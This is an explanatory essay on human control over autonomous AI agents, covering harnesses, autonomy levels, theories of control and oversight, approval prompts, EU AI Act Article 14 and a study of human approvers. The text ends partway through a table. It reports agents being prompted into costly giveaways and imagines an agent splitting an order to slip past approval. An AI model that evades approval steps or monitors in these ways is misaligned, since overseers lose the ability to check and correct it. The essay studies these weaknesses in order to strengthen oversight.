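# Human control over autonomous AI agents: what it consists in and how it erodes

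## AI agents and the people who supervise them

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, accounts and data, without a person spelling out each step. Companies use agents to repair software, answer customers, order stock and pay bills. Human control over agents means, roughly, that people can set the agents' goals, change them and get the agents to achieve them. The usual assurance is that a human "stays in the loop", meaning that a person performs some step in the agent's work. Whether that step gives the person any power over the outcome depends on how agents work, who is watching them and what those people can do.

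### How an agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. An ordinary program around it, which engineers call a harness, turns it into an agent. Ricciuti (2026), in *A complete Agentic Engineering glossary*, defines an agent as a program that calls a language model in a loop and has power over certain operations, such as writing files or searching the web. Suppose the task is to pay a supplier's invoice. The cycle runs as follows:

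1. The program sends the model the goal, its instructions, a list of available tools and a record of everything so far.
2. The model returns text, which is either a finished answer or a request to use a tool, for instance to look up the purchase order that matches the invoice.
3. The program runs the tool, using whatever passwords or keys it holds.
4. The program adds the result to the record and calls the model again.

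This repeats until the model returns a final answer or a stopping rule ends the run. Ross (2026) points out in *The Agentic Loop* that the programmer has to keep the record, without which the conversation cannot continue. Real Python's *Build an AI Agent From Scratch in Python* implements a basic working loop in about 90 lines of code.

The model proposes an action and the program, or harness, executes it, so a rule, another program or a person can stop the action before it is carried out. The harness also handles permissions, retries and stopping rules, and it shapes the agent a great deal. *A Visual Guide to Agent Harnesses* (Grootendorst, 2026) compares four open-source harnesses and concludes that the same model inside each gives "four completely different agents". An outsider who knows which model a firm uses therefore knows fairly little about what the firm's agents can do.

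An agent also needs resources from people or organisations that could withhold them. Every pass through the loop calls a model that runs on someone's servers, and someone pays for the call. The agent needs valid credentials to use a code repository, a mailbox or a bank, and some tasks require money to spend. ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026), a short summary of an article on always-on agents, describes products that come with their own computing power, access to the user's accounts, schedules that start them without a prompt and, in some cases, the ability to pay for things. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents and found that nearly all of them rely on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini.

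One agent can hand work to another much as it calls a tool. The first sends a request, and the second runs its own loop and returns the result. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialised medical agent. The paper calls the chatbot the medical agent's "user" because it made the request.

When one agent delegates a task to another, people must be able to trace who authorised it. If a maintenance agent asks a purchasing agent to renew a software licence, for example, the purchasing agent spends the firm's money at the request of another program. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research and its companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) warn that in such cases it can be unclear which agent acted, or on whose authority. They recommend giving each agent its own identity, with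 credentials that expire and cannot be transferred, and logging the whole chain of delegation.

### How long and how widely agents work unattended

"How long can an agent work alone?" has several answers, because people time different things.

Elapsed time is the simplest measure of a task's length. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a manufacturer's parts in stock. It gets quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. The task takes most of a month, but the agent works only in short bursts between long waits.

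An agent's running time is how long it works before it stops or somebody steps in. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. These data are nearly a year old and come from interactive sessions, in which a person is present. Other people have since run agents with nobody present. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (2026), the software developer Holloran describes a small computer that starts an unattended Claude Code session five times a day. The agents work through eight code repositories, repair failing tests, build requested features and propose the changes, which Holloran reviews and merges.

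The most quoted figure, the "time horizon", measures neither of these. It is published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and gives the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons at 50% and 80% reliability. METR published new measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. An agent may need far less than a week to finish such a task. If the week is a 50% horizon, about half the attempts at tasks of that length fail.

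The gains are also uneven. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models do best on tasks where a program can check the answer, which include much software maintenance but not deciding whether to accept a supplier's excuse for a late delivery.

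*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said their organisations were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year before. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

Firms seem less sure about dropping human review. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports on surveys by the technology outlet VentureBeat. In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents said they let some changes to live systems through on automated checks alone, or would within a year. In August, the figure was 56%. Such a large fall in one month may be partly due to differences in who responded, and both figures combine current practice with plans.

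AI companies have probably gone furthest in handing work over to agents. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic began to publish data on how it oversees its own agents. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article on those data, reports that the agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026 and that monitoring software blocked about one in 47,000 of them. Still, none of the research and development work that Anthropic measured ran entirely without people.

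### A firm with 200 agents

In a hypothetical example, a firm runs 200 agents that maintain its software and pay its suppliers. Each agent takes 500 actions a day, where an action is one use of a tool, such as reading a file, changing code or sending a payment. Five people supervise the agents.

The agents take 200 × 500 = 100,000 actions a day. If the supervisors divide the work evenly, each is responsible for 40 agents and 20,000 actions a day. Over 30 days the agents take 3 million actions, about 0.3% of the decisions that Anthropic counted in a single month. Decisions and actions may not be the same unit, but the hypothetical firm is not an extreme case.

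### Five levels of autonomy

Those five people's work depends on the role the agents' design leaves them. Feng and colleagues, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, sort agents into five levels by the user's role. The last column below applies their scheme to the firm's payments.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Paying invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent acts only on request | A clerk handles each invoice and calls on the agent to find the matching order |
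| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and work with the agent; can take over its part at any time | Clerk and agent split the day's invoices |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction; can pause the agent, but may have no way to take over | The agent works through the batch and consults the clerk on disputed bills |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent meets an obstacle or needs sign-off | The agent pays routine bills and requests approval for large ones |
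| 5 | Observer | Reads the logs; can only switch everything off | The agent pays every bill |

The step from level 2 to level 3 is easy to overlook. At level 2, a collaborator who dislikes the agent's work can edit it or finish the job themselves, whereas a consultant at level 3 may have to send a message and wait for a new version.

Feng and colleagues argue that the developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy, and that it does not simply follow from the model's capability. A very capable agent can still have to consult its user before every action. Anthropic's data give this some support. The longest runs of Claude Code rose smoothly, whereas they should have jumped with each new model if capability alone determined autonomy. This evidence is suggestive at most, because the product was gaining users quickly over those months and the longest runs shortened somewhat after mid-January.

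The levels don't measure how much an agent is able to do, which Feng and colleagues treat separately as "agency". A level 3 agent with access to the firm's bank account could do far more harm than a level 5 agent whose only tool is a calculator. They also concede that neighbouring levels can carry similar risks. For example, a level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval to start earning money on its own is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs none.

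Their definition of the user includes other AI agents, which is a larger gap for anyone interested in *human* control. If the firm's maintenance agent approves the purchasing agent's orders, the arrangement can count as level 4 even though no human is involved.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three older terms, familiar from the debate over autonomous weapons, describe a person's role in an agent's process. Usage varies, but their core meanings are fairly stable. A human is *in the loop* when the person performs a step in the process, usually an approval. A human is *on the loop* when the process runs by itself while the person watches and can step in. Humans are *out of the loop* when nobody is watching or nobody could step in before the action takes effect. Levels 1 to 4 put someone in the loop at some point if the user is human, while Level 5 puts someone on the loop at best.

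These terms describe single steps better than whole agents. Holloran is out of the loop while the sessions run, but in the loop when the proposed changes are waiting to be merged. This makes statistics about humans in the loop hard to interpret. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the tool uses it sampled from its customers' agents had a human in the loop "in some way". The share with some human involvement was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. The company's own model made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see any review customers did afterwards, so the true shares may well be higher. A more basic limit is that the figures measure whether a person was present, not what that person could change.

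### Who the humans are

At the invented firm, several parties could claim a share of control. The user is whoever sets a task, perhaps an engineer who reports a fault. The deploying organisation is the firm itself, which employs the five supervisors and decides which accounts the agents can open and how much they can spend. The developer is often two companies, one that trains the model and another that builds the agent around it. The state makes the rules that bind all of them.

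Bengio and colleagues divide the practical work among several parties. To keep an agent's permissions narrow, for example, they want agent developers to tie permissions to the current task, deployers to decide which out-of-scope actions need fresh authorisation, and cloud platforms to supply isolated environments for agents to run in. They conclude that no single party can ensure that agents are reliable and secure.

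Supervision is difficult partly because the developer of a model and the firm using it know and control different things. The developer can alter or withdraw the model for every customer at once, but knows little about any one customer's agents. Anthropic, for example, could not reliably tell which requests from outside customers belonged to the same session of work. The firm knows what its agents are for, but usually cannot retrain the model they run on.

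People with no formal role can steer an agent too. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business in its offices. Employees got steep discounts by prompting Claude for them, and the business lost money. A later version, with a second agent as "CEO", did much better at Anthropic. But the same system lost over $1,000 at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

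The state acts more slowly than the other parties that supervise agents. Gardhouse and colleagues examine the European Union's AI Act, which divides duties among model providers, AI system providers and the organisations that deploy the systems. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement. They argue that the Act assumes a system stays much the same after its release and that each party's role is clear, and that agents fit neither assumption well. Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and many agents may fall outside that class. Lawmakers have postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

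## Control: setting goals and getting them reached

Users, firms, developers and governments can all claim some control over the same agents, and their claims are hard to compare without a definition of control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even long discussions of "loss of control" seldom establish what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is any state of the world, or range of states, that somebody wants.

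Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. A lottery winner has not controlled the draw either, because chance alone produced the win. How reliably a goal must be reached to count as control depends on the goal and on who sets it. A firm might be content if its agents pay one invoice in 100 late, but alarmed if they send one payment in 100 to the wrong account.

Chin and colleagues also separate the *entity* that sets goals from the *system* it uses to pursue them. At the invented firm with 200 agents and five supervisors, the entity is the management, and the system includes the agents, the supervisors, the bank accounts and the software that connects them. Management can control the system without directing every part of it. The paper gives the example of a shepherd with a dog, who controls the flock without controlling each sheep.

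### Four requirements

Chin and colleagues list four things an entity needs to be in control. Much of the list comes from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations.

The firm must be able to set goals and to change them later. Suppose management told the agents in January to pay every supplier within 30 days. In June cash is short, and management wants to pay small suppliers first. If nobody can find which instruction files contain the January rule, the agents will keep working effectively toward a goal the firm has dropped. Goals come in levels, and some failures don't require changing the highest one. If a payment method fails, the firm can switch to another and keep its larger aim of staying on good terms with suppliers.

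Reaching a goal takes a repeated cycle of sensing, deciding and intervening. An agent runs this cycle itself, and its supervisors run a slower one around it. For example, they read the payment log, judge that a payment is a duplicate, and recall it. The cycle fails if any step fails. The log may omit the reason for a payment, the supervisor may have no time to judge it, or the recall may reach the bank too late. Deciding well also requires a good model of what one is trying to control. A supervisor who doesn't know that a supplier bills in two instalments will mistake the second payment for a duplicate and recall it.

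A firm can have such a cycle and still be unable to deal with what happens. It also needs *requisite variety*, which covers the strength, speed and range of its responses. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice, and only the latter counts. Suppose all five supervisors have the right to suspend any agent, but an unwritten rule forbids them to stop payments in the last week of a quarter. In that week they have fewer responses than their job descriptions list.

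Finally, the subgoals that the firm gives its agents have to serve its larger goals without obstructing one another. A maintenance agent told to close as many fault reports as possible can close them without repairing anything. A purchasing agent that pays early to earn discounts works against a treasury agent that holds on to cash. Rules can correct such behavior, but every rule also limits how agents can respond to events. If agents may buy only from approved suppliers, the firm is safer from fraud but can't get a part when its only approved supplier runs out. Chin and colleagues accept that control is never absolute, and that an entity can control one goal and not another.

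### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The point about variety rests on a theorem that Ashby proves with a table in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A disturbance determines the row, a regulator selects a column based on that row, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. If no outcome appears twice in the same column, then with *r* rows and *c* columns the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below *r*/*c*.

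Suppose there are 12 kinds of fault and 3 possible responses, and any single response leads different faults to different outcomes. Each response can then produce a given outcome for at most one fault, so the three responses together can produce it for at most three. The 12 faults therefore lead to at least 12/3 = 4 kinds of outcome.

Suppose the firm's agents overpay suppliers by one of twelve amounts, from $100 to $1,200 in steps of $100. The supervisors have three form letters, for reclaiming $100, $500 or $900.

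| Overpayment | Letter reclaims | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| $100, $200, $300 or $400 | $100 | $0, $100, $200 or $300 |
| $500, $600, $700 or $800 | $500 | $0, $100, $200 or $300 |
| $900, $1,000, $1,100 or $1,200 | $900 | $0, $100, $200 or $300 |

The three letters leave four different results, the fewest that any three letters could leave. Only three of the twelve overpayments come out at zero. The supervisors would need twelve letters to bring them all to zero.

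Ashby's phrase for the law is "variety can destroy variety". He also states it in logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. The variety of the outcomes is then at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses. Here the minimum is log₂ 12 − log₂ 3 = 2 bits, or four outcomes.

The law holds under these assumptions:

- Under any one response, different faults end differently.
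- The regulator knows which fault has occurred before it responds.
- Each fault gets exactly one response. (Two letters in a row count as a further response.)
- Every kind of fault occurs sooner or later.
- The regulator cannot change the table itself.

The first assumption often fails for agents. A stop command can produce the same result for a dozen different faults, because it halts all payments. Ashby covers such cases too. If each outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the minimum number of outcomes falls to *r*/(*kc*), so with *k* = 4 the minimum in the example is 12/(4 × 3) = 1. One blunt response can therefore replace many specific ones if people can accept its result, though unpaid suppliers may not. Some disturbances need no response because a buffer absorbs them, as when a supplier returns a duplicate payment unasked. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online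 encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, subtracts a further term to account for this buffering.

If the supervisors cannot tell the faults apart, the outcome is worse than the formula implies. They have to send everyone the same letter, so the twelve faults still produce twelve different results.

Ashby stresses that the law does not depend on experiment, because it concerns the ways of arranging entries in a table. No future model can break it, but a firm cannot learn from it whether its own faults fit the table. The law also counts outcomes without regard to how harmful they are, so four outcomes may all be harmless, or one of them may be ruinous. In practice, a firm can use the law as a prompt to list its faults and the available responses, and to look for a fault that no response can bring to an acceptable end.

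Ashby also applied the law to dictators. He wrote that Hitler had only one man's capacity to regulate Germany, however total his control seemed. A supervisor of 40 agents can exceed this limit only by delegating to software or other people, whose goals must then be aligned too.

### Control and oversight

Some of what supervisors do is oversight rather than control. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) object that laws and standards use the two terms almost interchangeably. They reserve *control* for operational measures that take effect before or while a system runs, and use *oversight* for measures that come after the event or belong to policy and governance. Control aims to prevent failures, whereas oversight mostly detects them, repairs the damage or gives people reasons to do better next time.

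At the firm, a cap that blocks any payment above $10,000 is control, and a monthly audit is oversight. Live monitoring combines the two, since watching the payments is what Manheim and Homewood call active oversight and halting one is control. They point out that oversight can prevent a failure only through control. A supervisor who spots a bad payment but cannot stop it only learns of the failure sooner.

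Whether a measure counts as control or oversight depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human quality inspector at the end. If the line and the inspector are separate systems, the inspector oversees finished work, but if they are one system, the inspector is a human in the loop who controls what leaves the factory. The same applies to an engineer who reviews an agent's code before it goes live, because the review comes after the agent's work but before the customer sees it. Manheim and Homewood let management choose the boundary but want it stated, along with the risk that each measure should reduce.

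Manheim and Homewood use "control" more narrowly than Chin and colleagues do. They sort activities, whereas Chin and colleagues define an ability. An organization can have one kind of control without the other. A firm may have caps and approval steps everywhere and still fail to get its bills paid. A bank that reverses fraudulent transfers the next morning hasn't prevented them, but its customers keep their money, which was the goal. The broader sense seems better for judging whether people get what they want from agents, while Manheim and Homewood's is more useful for recording who does what, and when.

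### Tracking and tracing

A third account comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where the British campaign group Article 36 called in 2013 for "meaningful human control". In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued that policymakers and designers still had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant, and offered one. They started from a philosophical theory that people are morally responsible for an act if it came from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own, and they adapted both conditions to machines.

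*Tracking* requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. As well as producing good results, the system must be one that would have behaved differently if those reasons or facts had been different. Their example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted new pictures without error, but it relied on the snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. An agent that has never paid a fraudulent invoice may have a similar flaw. If it has caught fraud only because every fraudster so far used a free email address, it will pay the first one who uses a company address.

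*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to both understand what it can do and recognise that others may hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overrate the weapon. Nobody in either group meets both conditions, so tracing fails. The same problem could easily arise with a software team and a finance director.

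On this account, being in the loop is not enough for control, since a person there may only press a button when a light comes on. Control also does not require anyone to be close to the action. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (2022) contrasts this with engineering, where control is mainly a causal connection between a controller and a machine. Tracking depends instead on whether the machine's behaviour varies with people's reasons. These may be the reasons of designers or lawmakers rather than the operator, and they need not be good ones. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's view, a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack meets both conditions for control.

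### An owner who never looks

The firm's owner might have started the 200 agents a year ago and not looked at them since. If suppliers get paid when she would want, the software works, and nothing has happened that she would object to, she may be in control or only lucky.

Manheim and Homewood distinguish control from oversight by the measures in place, so the good results don't show whether the owner has either. If she capped the agents' spending before she turned away, she exercised control in advance, but she carries out no oversight and would not learn of a failure. If she set no limits, she has neither control nor oversight.

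Tracking depends on what would happen if she wanted something else. Suppose she told the agents to pay small suppliers within ten days. If they would then do so, they track her reasons. But if they pay in 30 days only because that is the default in the software she bought, their schedule suits her by coincidence, and they don't track her reasons. Tracing might fail for her but still hold for the firm, if an engineer understands the agents and accepts responsibility for them. The agents could then be under meaningful human control, though hardly under hers.

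Chin and colleagues rule out success by chance, but they do not require whoever sets the goals to do the sensing in person. The agents or the five supervisors can do it. Ashby similarly concludes that if a regulator holds the outcome to the target perfectly, whoever sets the target has complete control over the outcome, whatever the disturbances. So the owner's failure to look does not by itself deprive her of control, but she has no way to learn when her goals need changing. If a new tax rule made 30-day terms expensive, for example, she would not know to change them. Supervisors could solve this problem by reporting such things to her.

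A quiet year is therefore weak evidence of control. The agents took about 36 million actions in that time, all under the same instructions, so the record does not show how they would respond to a changed one. She would learn more by changing the payment terms for a few agents and checking what they do. If they comply, and someone would tell her when a change is due, she has control by delegation. If they comply but nobody would tell her, she can change what they do but does not know when she should. If they would carry on regardless, she has only been lucky, however long the luck lasts. Her leverage, meaning how quickly and with how few resources she can get a change made, is a separate matter.

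### Control over agents and control over outcomes

The owner wants working software and paid suppliers, and the agents are only a means to get them. Chin and colleagues complain that when writers on AI discuss loss of control, they usually mean control of the AI, and say less about control of the things people care about. They give the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook.

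A firm can have either kind of control without the other. Suppose fraudsters use agents to send a firm thousands of convincing invoices. The firm's agents follow every instruction, but the firm still cannot reliably pay the right people. Chin and colleagues describe real cases of this type, such as courts that receive floods of AI-generated fake evidence. In these cases, people lose control without any AI gaining it. Another firm might rent a closed agent product whose workings it cannot alter, but keep a second provider and two clerks who can pay bills by hand. That firm has little control over its agents but a good deal over whether its bills get paid.

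Wood (2026, *Ethics and Information Technology*) uses the distinction to defend risky tools. Someone who fires a gun blindly into the air is criminally negligent and does not control where the bullets land, but still controls the gun. Wood argues that, in general, people who choose a risky tool may control the tool without controlling the results. That seems right, but the example also shows that control over a tool may do little to protect people nearby. A firm that says its agents are "under control" may have shown only that the agents follow instructions.

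### The dispute over "meaningful human control"

Wood mainly criticises a strong version of the demand for meaningful human control, which requires a person to direct or watch a system while it operates. He objects that the works arguing hardest for meaningful human control often fail to specify what it would look like in practice. When they do specify it, the requirement can be a "ban in disguise". Article 36 and Human Rights Watch have asked for human control over each individual attack, which no weapon that selects its own targets could satisfy. The same standard would prohibit long-used anti-missile defences that few people object to. Requiring a person to control each of the firm's 100,000 daily actions would likewise prevent it from having 200 agents.

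Wood's alternative is control in advance. People can limit where, when and for how long a system operates, and what it may act on, and then let it run without watching. They have to understand the system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. Wood also assumes that people act in good faith, and he excludes systems that keep learning after release. He writes mainly about weapons but expects the argument to apply, with changes, to other fields.

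He also argues that control doesn't require tracking, using the example of a thermostat. Its owner sets the office to 72°F, forgetting that a colleague is coming whose medical condition requires a warmer room. The thermostat cannot respond to that moral reason, but it is plainly under its owner's control.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven answer that a device which misses many moral reasons may still track the relevant reasons of the person who deploys it, as the crude weapon did for the commander. The thermostat then meets the condition, but the condition now depends heavily on which reasons count as relevant, and critics wanted that specified.

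Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, defends some of this vagueness as deliberate. "Reasons" is a placeholder for goals, plans, norms and values, so that designers can fit the framework to cars, surgical robots or weapons. But he adds the difficulty that reasons do not always favour one action over the rest. If one supplier is cheaper and another treats its workers better, tracking the firm's reasons may not require an agent to choose one over the other.

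Other defenders have tried to supply the missing detail. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) concedes that the concept does not yet give engineers enough explicit guidance and that interpretations of it have diverged. He proposes general principles and a framework for any autonomous system, and reviews more specific efforts. For weapons, two researchers suggested if-then rules that determine what human control is required from the mission, the place and the manner of operation. For automated driving, Calvert and others devised a score for how much meaningful control each person involved can exercise over the vehicle.

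If-then rules would suit the firm's payments. If an invoice matches its order and the supplier is known, the agent pays. If the supplier's bank details have changed, a named employee calls the supplier before payment. An auditor could check whether the firm follows such rules, which nobody could do with a bare promise of meaningful control.

The concept can be made specific for a given task, but there is no agreement on how to do so in general. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of the medical literature, found no consistent picture of which conditions are essential. Tracing appeared in 17 of the records and tracking in 12. The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now speaks of "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which hardly seems more specific than "meaningful human control". Wood regards the new phrase as a continuation of the same idea.

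Wood wants to keep the idea and thinks it applies to some systems that look safe. Software that only recommends leaves every final choice to a person, but if that person trusts the software's judgement above their own and simply defers to it, Wood thinks they are not meaningfully controlling anything.

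## A human in the loop

Wood's worry about people who defer to software applies to the approval prompt, in which an agent asks permission for one action and waits for an answer. If the program around the agent actually waits, a refusal stops the action before it has any effect.

An approval step only lets a person answer yes or no to an action the agent has already chosen. If the firm's purchasing agent fails to renew a licence, no prompt appears, because the agent has proposed nothing. If it splits a $50,000 order into ten orders of $5,000, each one looks routine to a person who sees them one at a time. Somebody also has to decide in advance which actions require approval, and an action that nobody thought of goes ahead without a prompt.

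### What an approver needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that oversight is mainly meant to reduce risk, and that a person can do this reliably only under four conditions. Suppose a supervisor at the firm with 200 agents is asked to approve an $8,000 payment to a regular supplier whose bank details changed yesterday, a common sign of fraud.

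She needs *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. She has it if her refusal keeps the money in the account. If the agent then sends the payment from a second account, or the prompt treats a minute's silence as consent, her refusal is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option". An option with bad consequences still counts as a real one. For example, someone who stops a production line for no good reason may regret it, but they did have the power to stop it.

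*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about what the agent is doing, what could go wrong, how to intervene and what effect that would have. Her knowledge can have gaps as long as she knows enough to prevent the harm. But if the prompt shows only the supplier's name and the amount, she won't see the new bank details, however carefully she reads it.

She also needs *self-control*, meaning that she can choose any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion or boredom can take this away. Sterz and colleagues imagine a job monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles in which so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. Hiring someone more diligent is unlikely to solve the problem.

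Finally, she must want to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues call these *fitting intentions*. A firm can easily undermine them by accident. If her bonus depends on how fast suppliers get paid, every refusal costs her money. If a refusal requires a written report and an approval takes one click, she may approve payments she has doubts about.

On this account, oversight is effective only if all four conditions hold. Sterz and colleagues treat each as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough, so the list is better for finding faults in an approval step than for certifying that it has none. One fault can also undermine several conditions. Time pressure gives the overseer less chance to learn the facts, and if they have only a split second to override, they lose causal power too.

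Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve a computer's decision may add only a "veneer of human oversight" to an automated process, even if there are written rules for when to intervene. They think a human in the loop can provide control, but only if the approval step is deliberately designed to do so and whoever builds it gives a substantive argument that the system as built provides it.

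### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews 41 policy documents from around the world and finds three approaches. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

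The first is that people mostly can't do what the policies require. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often depart from algorithmic advice, but they typically make worse decisions when they do. They frequently overrule recommendations to release defendants, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the advice hasn't solved the problem, and in some experiments it made people trust wrong advice more. Green thinks the task is close to impossible, because institutions adopt algorithms that predict better than people do and then ask the same people to catch the errors.

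The second flaw is that a human's presence makes a bad system look safe. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence in the case because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless unless it is allowed to change decisions, and that any score that does change them needs to be good enough to do so.

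Green would instead make institutions justify the arrangement before they adopt it. An agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision, and run experiments showing that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. Green argues that everyone should assume human oversight doesn't work until there is evidence that it does.

This default seems right to me as a rule for governments, but the evidence is not all on one side.

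Green cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing human oversight before anyone has defined what would make it effective. Most of Green's evidence also concerns predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where nobody can know the right answer at the time. A person who reads an agent's request to delete a customer database can often judge it more easily.

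### Blame without control

Ineffective oversight can still determine who takes the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyses several well-known accidents with automated systems and their press coverage. The title is Elish's term for holding a human responsible for an action over which they had little control. EPIC, a professional organisation for ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest operator.

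Green describes a case from Detroit that fits the term. Police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The three companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective could have investigated better, but the department's leaders and the vendors had chosen to deploy such a system.

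The firm's approval log could have the same effect. If the supervisor approves the $8,000 payment and the money goes to a fraudster, the log shows her name and the time, but probably not that the prompt left out the new bank details. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible only if their first three conditions are met, so on their account she is not responsible for a danger she could not have known about.

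In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally linked to a drone crash, than overseers who had one. If approving an AI agent's actions is similar, a token approver may take the blame for a failure they felt little reason to prevent.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

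- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Remote biometric identification has a stricter rule. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although lawmakers can exempt policing and border control.

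Sterz and colleagues, who analysed the 2024 text, find most of their own conditions in this list. The last two items need causal power and self-control, while understanding and interpretation are forms of epistemic access. The list has little that corresponds to their condition of fitting intentions. They also find the list uneven, since a stop button is concrete but a "proper" understanding of a system could mean many things. The item on automation bias looks especially weak because a person can be aware of the bias and still have it. Green's review cites evidence that the bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check the system.

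The article sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Technical standards might supply more detail, but they are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025, last updated October 2026), the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

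This delay is part of why lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules, so Article 14 does not yet bind anyone. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The firm's agents don't obviously belong to either group.

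### A test with 1,053 approvers

The most direct evidence on approval prompts for agents comes from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) compares two ways of guarding that agent. In the first, the user approves individual commands. In the second, called auto mode, an automated check examines each command and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

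Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

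Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the check disagreed, and the remaining cells of this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
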